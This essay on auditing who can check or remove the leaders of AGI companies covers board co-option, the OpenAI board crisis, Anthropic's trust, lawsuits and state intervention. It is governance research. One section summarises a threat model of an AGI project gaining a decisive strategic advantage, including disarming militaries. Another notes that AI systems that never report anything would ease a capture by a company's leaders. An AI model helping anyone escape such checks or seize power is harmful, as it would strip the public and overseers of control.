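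A chief executive who wants to keep the job will prefer new directors who are less inclined to investigate. The sitting directors may agree to appoint them, because losing a talented leader would hurt the company. The new board then decides how closely to monitor the chief executive. A less independent board monitors less closely, so it finds fewer problems and dismisses the chief executive less often.

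Success gives a chief executive more bargaining power and the board less reason to investigate, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chief executive is worth either 10 more or 10 less than a replacement. If the board thinks there is a 60 percent chance of the better case, keeping this person has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. An investigation that revealed the truth would let the board dismiss a bad leader, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so investigating is worth 4. If a run of good results raises the board's estimate to 90 percent, keeping the chief executive is worth 8 and investigating adds only 1.

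The model predicts that a board's independence declines over a chief executive's tenure and that companies add independent directors after poor results. This decline resembles executive aggrandizement, with strong results in place of an electoral mandate. It differs in that nobody in the model breaks a rule or deceives anyone, which matters to an auditor. Each director can honestly believe that the bargain serves the company.

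Whether the model fits an AGI project depends on what the directors are there to protect. Hermalin and Weisbach's directors monitor the chief executive to find out whether he or she runs the business well. Directors who are supposed to prevent capture need different information, which record profits don't provide. If they let the profits reassure them anyway, the model describes their mistake fairly well. On the other hand, if AI systems came to do most of the work, the person at the top might be easier to replace and would have less bargaining power.

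Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, looked for this kind of weakening in large American companies. They measured "co-option", the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Where co-option was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and their pay was higher but no more closely tied to results. Monitoring was closer where a larger share of directors were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office. Directors who met the usual definition of independence but joined later made little difference.

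These patterns across firms can't prove that new directors feel loyal to the chief executive who welcomed them, because companies don't pick directors at random. The evidence also comes from ordinary companies, not AGI projects. But the evidence makes co-option worth tracking, and anyone can calculate it from published appointment dates. If six of a board's eight directors joined after the chief executive, co-option is 75 percent, even if the company calls all six independent.

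Co-option is an almost useless measure for a founder's company. Almost everyone joined after the founder did, so it starts close to 100 percent and has little room to rise. It is better to ask who selected each director and whether the founder could have refused.

### What a removal rate implies

Boards of large American firms fire only about 2 percent of their chief executives each year, according to Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). To reproduce a rate that low in his model, Taylor had to assume that the average board behaved as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that apparent cost to entrenchment and estimated that removing the cost would raise shareholder value by 3 percent.

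If the chance of removal is *h* each year and never changes, a leader's chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*

For a chief executive with a yearly removal rate of *h* = 0.02, the chance of lasting eight years is 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent. In a country that votes every four years, if incumbents lose one election in five, their yearly removal rate is 1 − 0.8^(1/4), or about 5.4 percent. If they lose two in five, the rate is about 12 percent.

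| Removal rate | Lasting 4 years | Lasting 8 years | Lasting 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced chief-executive turnover, 2 percent a year | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| Electoral defeat, one election in five | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| Electoral defeat, two elections in five | 60% | 36% | 13% |

The electoral figures describe parties as well as individual leaders, and the corporate figure leaves out chief executives who retired under quiet pressure. Researchers also disagree about which departures count as forced. The comparison still holds with a fair amount of measurement error. If the true rate of forced departures were 3 percent a year, a chief executive would have a 78 percent chance of avoiding removal for eight years, higher than under either electoral rate.

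A constant rate is the less plausible assumption, because co-option implies that *h* falls over time. Suppose a board starts with a 4 percent yearly chance of removing its leader. If that chance stays constant, the leader has a 72 percent chance of lasting eight years. If it halves every two years as friendlier directors join, the leader's chance of lasting eight years rises to 86 percent, and removal in the ninth year is much less likely than in the first.

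These numbers don't measure the chance that a board would act if its chief executive were trying to capture the company. A board that keeps a good leader for twenty years might still dismiss a dangerous one in a day. Average rates combine the two cases, and there is no sample of AGI companies that could be used to separate them. The rates are still a reason not to assume that a board with the power to dismiss a leader will use it about as readily as an electorate would.

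### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known attempt to remove the head of a leading AI company took place at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A nonprofit board controlled the company's business. Investors had no vote over this board, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. Its six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

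On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders used their four votes out of six to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave no details. By Sunday night they had appointed a second interim chief executive, and Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group and to take any colleagues who followed them.

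On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Many signers had money at stake because the company had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, November 21, less than five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

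In return for the directors leaving, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and the board hired a law firm to investigate what had happened. Altman rejoined the board after the investigation ended in March 2024.

The board clearly had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned its decision. The dismissal failed because the staff and Microsoft could together have left the directors in charge of a company with few employees. Someone auditing OpenAI's documents in October 2023 would have correctly found that four directors could remove the chief executive, but would have missed that they couldn't keep him out for a week.

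The episode doesn't show that Altman had captured OpenAI, or that the directors were right to dismiss him. An employee who thought the dismissal was a reckless mistake could reasonably see the letter as a check on the board that worked. The episode also doesn't show that every such dismissal would fail. The directors had prepared neither the staff nor Microsoft and had published no evidence. They might have succeeded if they had presented a documented case and chosen a successor whom the staff respected.

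*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes the episode as proof that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people, because it had protected its mission from shareholders while giving employees and a major supplier a large stake in its profits. Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson, that unaccountable guardians can do too much as well as too little. In their view, the board almost made the investors' stakes worthless and set back the mission it was defending, because most of the directors lost their seats and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

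Fried and Reiter's other case is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the companies set up a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Disputes stayed private for two decades. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever, which controlled operations and finance, enabled the licensee to keep selling there permanently.

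Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper, and two companies are a small sample. The paper is also mainly about the risk to investors rather than capture. But in both companies the guardians had a right to decide, and somebody else controlled what they needed to carry out the decision. Anyone assessing a board should therefore ask who would still come to work a week after a dismissal, and who would keep the computers running.

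### Who appoints the overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, which runs the business as a public benefit corporation, meaning that its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. According to OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove any of them at any time. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

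This gives the Foundation complete formal power over the company's board, but the two boards had almost the same members at the end of 2025. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The eighth, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. He chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, which can require OpenAI to hold back a model.

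One advantage of overlapping boards is that the people with the power to intervene already know the business. But an auditor who counted the boards as two separate checks would overstate the protection they provide. If the company's directors became too close to Altman, seven of the eight people who could replace them would be those same directors and Altman himself.

Six of those eight directors had joined since Altman became chief executive in 2019, which gives the 75 percent co-option of the earlier example. The other two were D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman, and Altman himself. But the later directors' joining dates don't show whether they would vote against him, and some of them joined when the company was under pressure to show that it had independent oversight.

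At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic said in its 2023 description of the trust that the trustees hold no financial stake in the company. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When that chapter appeared, two of the five had left and nobody had replaced them. If the trust decided by simple majority, two of the remaining three trustees could then have chosen most of Anthropic's future board.

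If a simple majority of Anthropic's seven directors can dismiss the chief executive, the four whom the trust now elects could do so without any founder's help, but only if all four agreed. The trustees can't dismiss managers themselves. If the directors they elected refused to act, the trustees would have to elect new ones, and how long that took would depend on when the directors' terms ended and whether the trust could remove them early.

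Short terms for trustees also have drawbacks. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that foundations do better when their directors think of themselves as a company's "virtual owners", which a trustee on a one-year term may never do. Such a short term also lets a majority of trustees quickly drop a troublesome colleague without any outsider's approval.

The trust can also lose its power. Anthropic's 2023 description includes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and suggest it may be why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. When they wrote, in May 2026, the switch looked like a protection for investors. Since the listing, the founders have held a narrow majority of votes. If those votes count toward the failsafe, investors can no longer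 use it without the agreement of the founders, who could themselves use it with enough allies.

Compared with OpenAI's Foundation, the trust is more separate from the company it oversees and probably knows less about it. Neither has publicly removed a chief executive under its present rules, so the evidence about both still comes from their written rules.

### A few directors or millions of voters

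There is a serious case that a company is better placed than a country to remove its leaders. Four directors dismissed Altman in an afternoon. Hungarians who wanted Orbán gone lost three elections before they won one, and he had rewritten the constitution before the first of them. Directors can also act on confidential evidence, without having to persuade millions of people who have other concerns. If Graham and Svolik are right that voters do little to punish undemocratic behaviour, a few well-informed directors might easily do better.

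In Hungary, Orbán packed the court, reshaped the media regulator and redrew the districts, but he couldn't replace the roughly eight million people on the electoral roll, who could still vote him out after nearly every other check was gone. A company's board has no comparable electorate behind it. Once most of its members are willing to protect the leader, the board can still dismiss the leader but won't. Shareholders might regain that power if their votes outweighed the founders', and staff might force a change if the company still needed them. Otherwise, someone outside the company has to remove the leader.

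The lack of an electorate therefore makes capture easier to complete and harder to undo, but not obviously harder to detect. A listed company has to publish who joined its board and when, whereas nobody can look up how eight million voters would react to the next small step. The private bargaining behind an appointment is harder to see. Timing matters more than it would in a country. Suppose five of seven directors would dismiss the chief executive for serious misconduct and two would not. Replacing one of the five with a loyalist leaves four votes, still a majority. Replacing a second leaves three, too few to dismiss the chief executive. If one of those seats changes hands each year, overseers have two years to object, and the first replacement will look ordinary.

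## Finding who can overrule the project from outside: courts and the state

When nobody inside a company can or will remove its leader, it is up to judges and the host state's government to do so. After Viktor Orbán captured Hungary's constitutional court, no other Hungarian court could overrule it. A company's leaders start out weaker than Orbán because they can't add seats to the courts or lower the judges' retirement age.

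This part of the template therefore needs changing. In a backsliding state, the warning sign is what leaders do to judges. A company's leaders can do little to judges, but they can keep disputes from reaching court, as SpaceX's arbitration clause and ban on class actions do.

### What a court needs before it can act

A judge can't open a case against a company just because its leaders look dangerous. Even a fully independent court can help only if someone with the right to sue proves with evidence that the leaders broke a legal duty and asks for an order that would still do some good.

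In the earlier example, the chief executive replaces three of the five members of a safety committee shortly before the release of a new model. A worried scientist outside the company almost certainly couldn't sue over this, for lack of standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. A shareholder with a large enough holding might be able to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Delaware allows only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of such a company's shares, or $2 million worth, to sue over its public purpose. The $2 million alternative applies only to companies listed on a stock exchange.

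That makes a very large difference at these companies' prices. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May, so 2 percent was worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offering price, 2 percent was worth about $22 billion, but once the company had listed, $2 million of stock, or roughly 24,000 shares, was enough to sue. The listing therefore gave far more people the right to sue, but all of them are shareholders, who may well prefer a profitable release to a cautious one.

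The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, has a similar weakness. It has a purpose but no named beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that they might sue trustees who hurt the company, but probably wouldn't sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and lucrative.

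If a shareholder with standing sues over the safety committee, the next obstacle is the business judgment rule, under which courts don't second-guess business decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The rule makes sense because companies have to take risks, and directors would take too few if a judge could punish every choice that turned out badly. But it means the judge mostly examines how the directors decided. If they met, read a memo about the three replacements and had nothing personal to gain, the shareholder will probably lose.

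The rule also covers how directors of a public benefit corporation weigh profit against the public purpose. A board can usually meet a duty to consider humanity's interests by considering them and then choosing profit. Scholars cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubt that the legal form can hold directors to account at all, and they add that directors of an ordinary company have nearly the same freedom to be generous.

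A precise rule is much easier to enforce than a broad purpose. If the charter bars the company from releasing a model without the committee's approval, releasing one anyway breaches the charter, and the business judgment rule doesn't excuse the breach. An auditor who wants to know whether a court could protect a check should look for a rule specific enough that someone could prove the leaders broke it.

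The next difficulty is getting evidence. Outsiders can see that three people left the committee, but not the message in which someone explained why. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect some company records. If a suit survives its early stages, each side has to hand over relevant documents in discovery, though leaders who expect this may write less down.

The last requirement is an effective remedy. A judge might reinstate the old committee or forbid the release. An award of damages would do little good, and if the company had already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), no order could retrieve them. Courts also rely on the government to enforce their orders, so a court can check an AGI project only while the government is willing and able to make the project obey.

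### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually the public at large, so there may be no private person with standing to sue. In the United States, that job falls mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. For a nonprofit like OpenAI's, typically only the attorney general and the nonprofit's own directors can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. This protects charities from harassing lawsuits by people who dislike how they spend their money, but it makes enforcement depend heavily on one office, which has thousands of other charities to oversee and many other duties.

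In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake in it. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, the company dropped that part of the plan. On October 28, 2025, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the revised version, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a memorandum of understanding with the company.

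In return, OpenAI agreed that the OpenAI Foundation would control the company's board and that the Foundation's safety committee could hold back a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors who were not on that board. The company must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

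These would be much easier to enforce in court than a founding purpose, because a future attorney general would only have to show that the company overruled the committee or gave no notice, not argue about what "benefit the public" meant in 2015. Requiring two separate directors also reduces the overlap between the two boards, though two people out of eight can't outvote the rest.

However, the attorneys general had the most leverage while OpenAI still needed them not to object. If the company breaks an undertaking now, somebody has to notice, decide that it matters and sue one of the most valuable companies in the country. A later attorney general who thinks competition with China matters more could decline to enforce the undertakings, and it isn't clear who else could. Voters in Delaware and California do elect their attorneys general, which gives them some indirect influence over OpenAI,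 but hardly anyone chooses an attorney general based on how one company's safety committee is overseen.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself, and his case shows how the requirements work in practice. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which binds the recipient to a particular charitable purpose. He said OpenAI had broken that trust by becoming in effect a closed, profit-making company.

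Musk first asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to stop the restructuring until the trial. She refused in March 2025 because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to her order as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge had strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the change if there was a trust, but that Musk had no standing to challenge it if there wasn't. Both his right to sue and the duty he was suing over depended on what a few people had agreed in emails almost ten years earlier.

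OpenAI then asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case in its favour without a trial. She declined on January 15, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Her order, published as FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, discusses who may enforce a charitable trust. In California, only the attorney general could do so until 1964, when the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over UCLA's failure to properly fill a professorship the donor had endowed. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk, as a donor, had standing too.

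OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any right to enforce the terms of his gifts by donating through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give up the money and take the tax deduction at once, and can then only advise on where the money goes. The judge also rejected this argument, because it would have left donors unable to enforce the terms of a large share of charitable gifts. The choice of law still mattered, because Delaware doesn't let donors sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Musk got to trial by relying on the terms of a trust under California law.

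Discovery produced evidence that no outside auditor could have obtained. In November 2017, after Greg Brockman and Sam Altman assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The judge found that Brockman's notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive, but did not find that he had deceived anyone. According to AP, OpenAI's position was that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this.

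Musk lost because he sued too late. OpenAI had changed in stages. Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new entity. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". At trial he had to persuade the jury that he couldn't have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023 because it had been gradual.

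The nine jurors rejected this on May 18, 2026, after about two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The verdict form required the jurors to stop once they found a claim late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

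In the template, small steps keep opponents from coordinating. Musk's defeat suggests that they also make it hard to sue in time. Someone who sues over the first step has little harm to show and no documents, but the time limit may pass while they wait for both. Telling critics early can even help the leaders. OpenAI used Altman's unanswered emails to argue that Musk had known for years. An auditor can guard against this by recording when each possible claimant learned of each step and when their right to sue will lapse.

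Musk may be a poor claimant to generalise from. He wanted any damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board, but he also owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI told the jury that he was trying to hobble a competitor. He could have wanted both to help the charity and to hurt a rival. Few people can pay for a case like this, and those who can are quite likely to be rivals.

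Musk promised to appeal. A party normally has to wait until the whole case is over, and the court still had antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims to decide, so on May 19 he asked for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost. When Mondaq reviewed the case, some time after August 10, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had filed no notice of appeal. The appeal that his company xAI did file concerns a separate dispute over trade secrets. In July Gonzalez Rogers also appointed a retired judge to mediate, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*, so the question of the founding purpose may end in a private settlement. (Whether litigation of this length could keep up with AI progress is a separate problem.)

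### Why a host state might be able to stop a company

Governments can act without waiting for a claimant. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar base an argument on this in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note they describe as work in progress. They ask when the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone having chosen it for that role.

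MacAskill and Hadshar assume that developers can make AGI do what they intend. Somebody then has to choose what it will be loyal to, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AI speeds up its own development and improves very rapidly (an intelligence explosion), the project could soon have systems far more capable than people. It might automate nearly all of the economy, raise an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building similar systems. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else, including states. MacAskill and Hadshar say that this is speculative.

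They think a private company is less likely to reach that point than a government project or an international consortium. A company's government starts with far more force than the company, can watch what it is doing, and can seize control or threaten to once it sees the company becoming extremely powerful. Nobody has the same power over a government's own project, though other countries could threaten war or cut off the supply of chipmaking equipment.

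This argument is convincing about who would win a confrontation, since in 2026 no AI company could resist the police, let alone the army. But the argument holds only if the confrontation happens early enough. Forethought notes in passing that the project gets its decisive advantage "unless quickly checked by other actors". If the company reaches that advantage before the state acts, the state's original superiority no longer matters.

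The government must notice what is happening, decide that it justifies intervening, and intervene while it is still more powerful than the company. Each step can fail on its own. A company that keeps its best systems for its own use may be hard to monitor. Even officials who can see everything may disagree for months about what it means. The government may also depend on the company for intelligence analysis or cyber defence, in which case seizing the company would initially weaken the government itself. And if the company's leaders can offer the head of government something valuable, such as help winning the next election, the government may decide that it has no reason to intervene.

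### The government and the companies in 2026

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the clearest recent case of the US government using its power against a leading AI developer. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, and in late February 2026 it gave the company a few days to agree. When the deadline passed on February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

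Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She found it likely that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly disagreeing with it. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined, while it considered the case, to suspend a related designation made under a different statute.

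The government went from an ultimatum to a federal ban within a week, which is encouraging for the host-state argument because it shows a willingness to confront an AI company. But the government acted because Anthropic had refused to do something, not because the company's leaders had escaped their checks. It also didn't come close to taking control of the company. It mostly stopped buying the product, and Anthropic still went public nine months later. The six-month phase-out also suggests that even in early 2026 the Pentagon couldn't easily stop using the product at once.

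Judge Lin's ruling shows that a court could still restrain a government that was pressuring a company, which would be valuable if the government were trying to escape its checks. But the courts' independence could also delay a justified government takeover. If officials moved to take over a project whose leaders had captured it, those leaders would quickly sue, and they would be entitled to a hearing.

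The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 takes a gentler approach. AI companies agreed with the administration to have an outside auditor and a committee of the board oversee their internal controls. The agreement is voluntary, so it falls at the second of a court's requirements: a company that ignores the auditor has broken a promise but probably no legal duty. (A listed company that told investors it was complying when it wasn't could be in more trouble, but with its investors.)

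The accord could give outsiders a better view of the project, which the host-state argument needs. Whether it does depends on who can replace the auditor, what the auditor can see, and who receives the auditor's reports. If the chief executive can replace the auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee that the chief executive's allies appoint, the arrangement belongs in the same row of the inventory as a published company policy. An auditor who could see the most advanced internal systems and report directly to an official with the power to intervene would be far more useful, even without veto power.

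### When the rescuer is the danger

The main objection to relying on the state is that the state may capture the project itself. A government that can take an AGI company away from a reckless chief executive can also take it away from a responsible one. If the government is already backsliding, a leader like Orbán, with a two-thirds majority in parliament, may already have weakened the courts, legislature and press that would otherwise limit how he used AGI.

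A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer turns on. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company's leaders escape their checks. Suppose the state steps in successfully three times out of four when they do, and that four times out of five its own checks hold afterwards. The chance that the project ends up in unchecked hands then has three parts:

- the leaders escape and nobody stops them: 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 percent
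- the state stops them, but nobody can check the state: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 3 percent
- the leaders were properly constrained, but a government takes the project anyway and escapes its own checks: 0.80 × *x*

If *x* is the chance of an unprovoked takeover by an unchecked government, the total risk is 8 percent plus 0.8*x* with a state able to intervene, compared with 20 percent without one. The state's power to intervene therefore reduces the total risk only if *x* is below 15 percent.

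Nobody knows the true values, which will differ between countries and change from one election to the next. But the structure is useful because the last line covers the most common situation, in which the company's leaders have done nothing wrong. A fairly small chance that the government abuses its power can cancel out most of the good it does as a rescuer. *x* may be tiny in a stable democracy, but it would have been unwise to assume so in Hungary after 2012 or Turkey after 2014.

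MacAskill and Hadshar take this risk seriously but conclude that the world-government scenario counts in favour of a government-led project over a private one, because democratic government was designed and tested for political power and corporate governance was not. They also expect the government to intervene in a private project anyway, and worry that it would then set up the replacement in haste. Their preferred remedy is to involve several democracies. The weak point in their argument is that it assumes the government will stay democratic after it takes over the project, when an AGI project might make it much easier for that government to stop being democratic.

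Anyone evaluating a particular company therefore also needs to assess whether the host state's courts would hear a challenge to a takeover, whether the government would obey their rulings, and whether a law specifies who would run the project after an intervention and for how long. If not, the state's superior force still protects against the company's leaders, but an auditor shouldn't count it as a check on what happens to the technology.

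### The East India Company, 1773 to 1858

Britain spent 85 years bringing the East India Company under control. The company received its royal charter in 1600 as a trading business. By 1765 it had won a war in Bengal and gained the right to collect taxes there from many millions of people. It had its own army and made its own treaties. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in London, it ran short of money and asked the government for a loan.

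Parliament lent the East India Company money and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general with a council of four, named the first holders of these posts, and required the company's directors to show ministers their correspondence about Indian revenue and military affairs. It also provided for a royal court in Calcutta whose judges the company didn't choose.

In early 1780 the court sent officers to enforce an order against a landholder, the Raja of Cossijurah. The judges had standing orders from the king, a claimant and a legal remedy, but the company controlled the troops, and the governor-general's council sent soldiers to stop the officers. The next year Parliament responded by largely exempting the governor-general and council from the court's authority over their official acts.

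The company also had allies in London. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put commissioners in charge of the company. The company campaigned against it, George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. The king then dismissed the ministry that had proposed it. Pitt's milder India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could read and alter the company's political instructions to India, but left the directors in charge of trade and most appointments.

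After that, the state took away the company's powers one at a time. In 1813 Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea, and in 1833 it ended the company's commercial business, leaving it to govern India on the Crown's behalf. The rebellion of 1857 led to the Government of India Act 1858, which transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown.

This looks like backsliding in reverse, with the state removing the company's freedom in small legal steps while the directors went on meeting. It supports the view that a host state can subdue even a company with an army. Two circumstances made this much easier than it might be with AGI. First, the company needed a loan from Parliament in 1773 and a renewal of its charter every twenty years, which gave ministers a regular occasion to demand more. Most modern corporations have perpetual charters, and a dominant AGI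 project may never be short of money, so an auditor should find out what else it still needs from the government, such as permits for power stations or export licences. Second, the company's soldiers were in India, several months away by sea, while its directors lived in London, where the government could arrest them. The company never had anything close to a decisive advantage over Britain itself, so the government could take its time.

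The people of Bengal could not overrule the East India Company. The famine had killed a large part of the population, possibly millions, before Parliament passed its first act to regulate the company. In 1858 the British government took over from the company and ruled India for almost another ninety years, and the people of Bengal had no vote in that government either.

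## Counting the people whose cooperation is needed

Leaders of states depend on the cooperation of many people. In 1780 the governor-general's council in Bengal could defy a royal court only because the council's soldiers obeyed it. More than 250 legislators had to vote for Hungary's 2011 constitution, and officials then had to retire judges, redraw districts and run elections under the new rules. A comparable step in an AGI project might take half a dozen people, so far fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

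### Who has to act and who has to keep quiet

An auditor has to count the people needed for one specific step, because "capturing the company" is too vague. Suppose the chief executive of an AGI company, who isn't a director, wants to take away its safety committee's power to block a release, and the company's rules let four of the seven directors do this. Four directors have to vote for the change, a lawyer has to draft it, and the engineer in charge of releases has to act on it. Perhaps forty more people would notice, including the other three directors, the committee's members and the staff who work with them. The chief executive only needs these forty not to tell anyone who could reverse the change, such as a trust that elects the directors.

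The six and the forty are worth listing separately. A leader can get past a refusal by finding someone else to do the job, so a person who has to act is a check only if the leader can't replace them in time. A witness can be a check even if they are easy to replace. If the chief executive dismisses the lawyer and hires another, the first lawyer still knows what the chief executive asked for. But a witness does little good if nobody with the power to intervene will listen.

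If each of *n* people independently refuses or reports with probability *p*, the chance that all of them comply is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance that each person refuses or reports | All 3 comply | All 10 comply | All 100 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 5 percent | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20 percent | 51% | 11% | almost never |

In the safety committee example, suppose each of the six people who have to act has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chief executive can't replace any of them, and each of the forty witnesses has a 1 percent chance of reporting. The step then succeeds with probability 0.9⁶ × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 36 percent. If AI systems that never report anything replace 36 of the witnesses, that rises to about 51 percent, even though the votes on the board haven't changed.

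Nobody knows these rates for a real company. They also depend on what people are asked to do, since far more people would refuse to falsify a safety test than to reschedule a meeting. The formula is mainly useful for showing how much protection disappears when fewer people are needed.

### Why refusals come together

The assumption that each person decides independently is almost certainly wrong. People at the same company hear the same explanation, often own shares in that company, and watch what their colleagues do before they decide.

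Suppose a step has an even chance of looking routine to everyone, in which case nobody refuses. Otherwise it looks wrong, and each person refuses with probability 10 percent. The average refusal rate is still 5 percent, but the chance that all of a hundred people comply is now about 50 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Adding another hundred people would barely change this, because half the time nobody would see a reason to object. Adding one person who learns about the step from somebody other than the chief executive would help more.

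Refusals can spread, as they did when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in November 2023. It is very unlikely that so many would have made that threat if each had decided alone.

In a large group, everyone can also wait for someone else to act. All forty witnesses benefit if one of them reports the chief executive, but only that one risks a career. Three people who know that nobody else can stop the leader can't leave it to others. If they trust each other, they can agree on what to do in one conversation, and they might decide to remove the leader instead of merely refusing to cooperate. So the 86 percent in the table could overstate how safe a leader with three essential colleagues is.

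### The winning coalition

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by two numbers. *S* is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a one-party state it might be the party's members. *W* is the size of the winning coalition, which is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

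A leader can reward supporters with public goods, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, which go only to the people the leader picks. In the paper's example, a leader has $1,000 and could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the winning coalition has ten people, the leader can instead give each of them $100, which they would prefer. If it has a hundred, each would get only $10, so they would rather have the public good. With fifty, the two options are worth the same to each supporter. Leaders therefore tend to pay off their supporters unless they need so many that they have to govern well instead.

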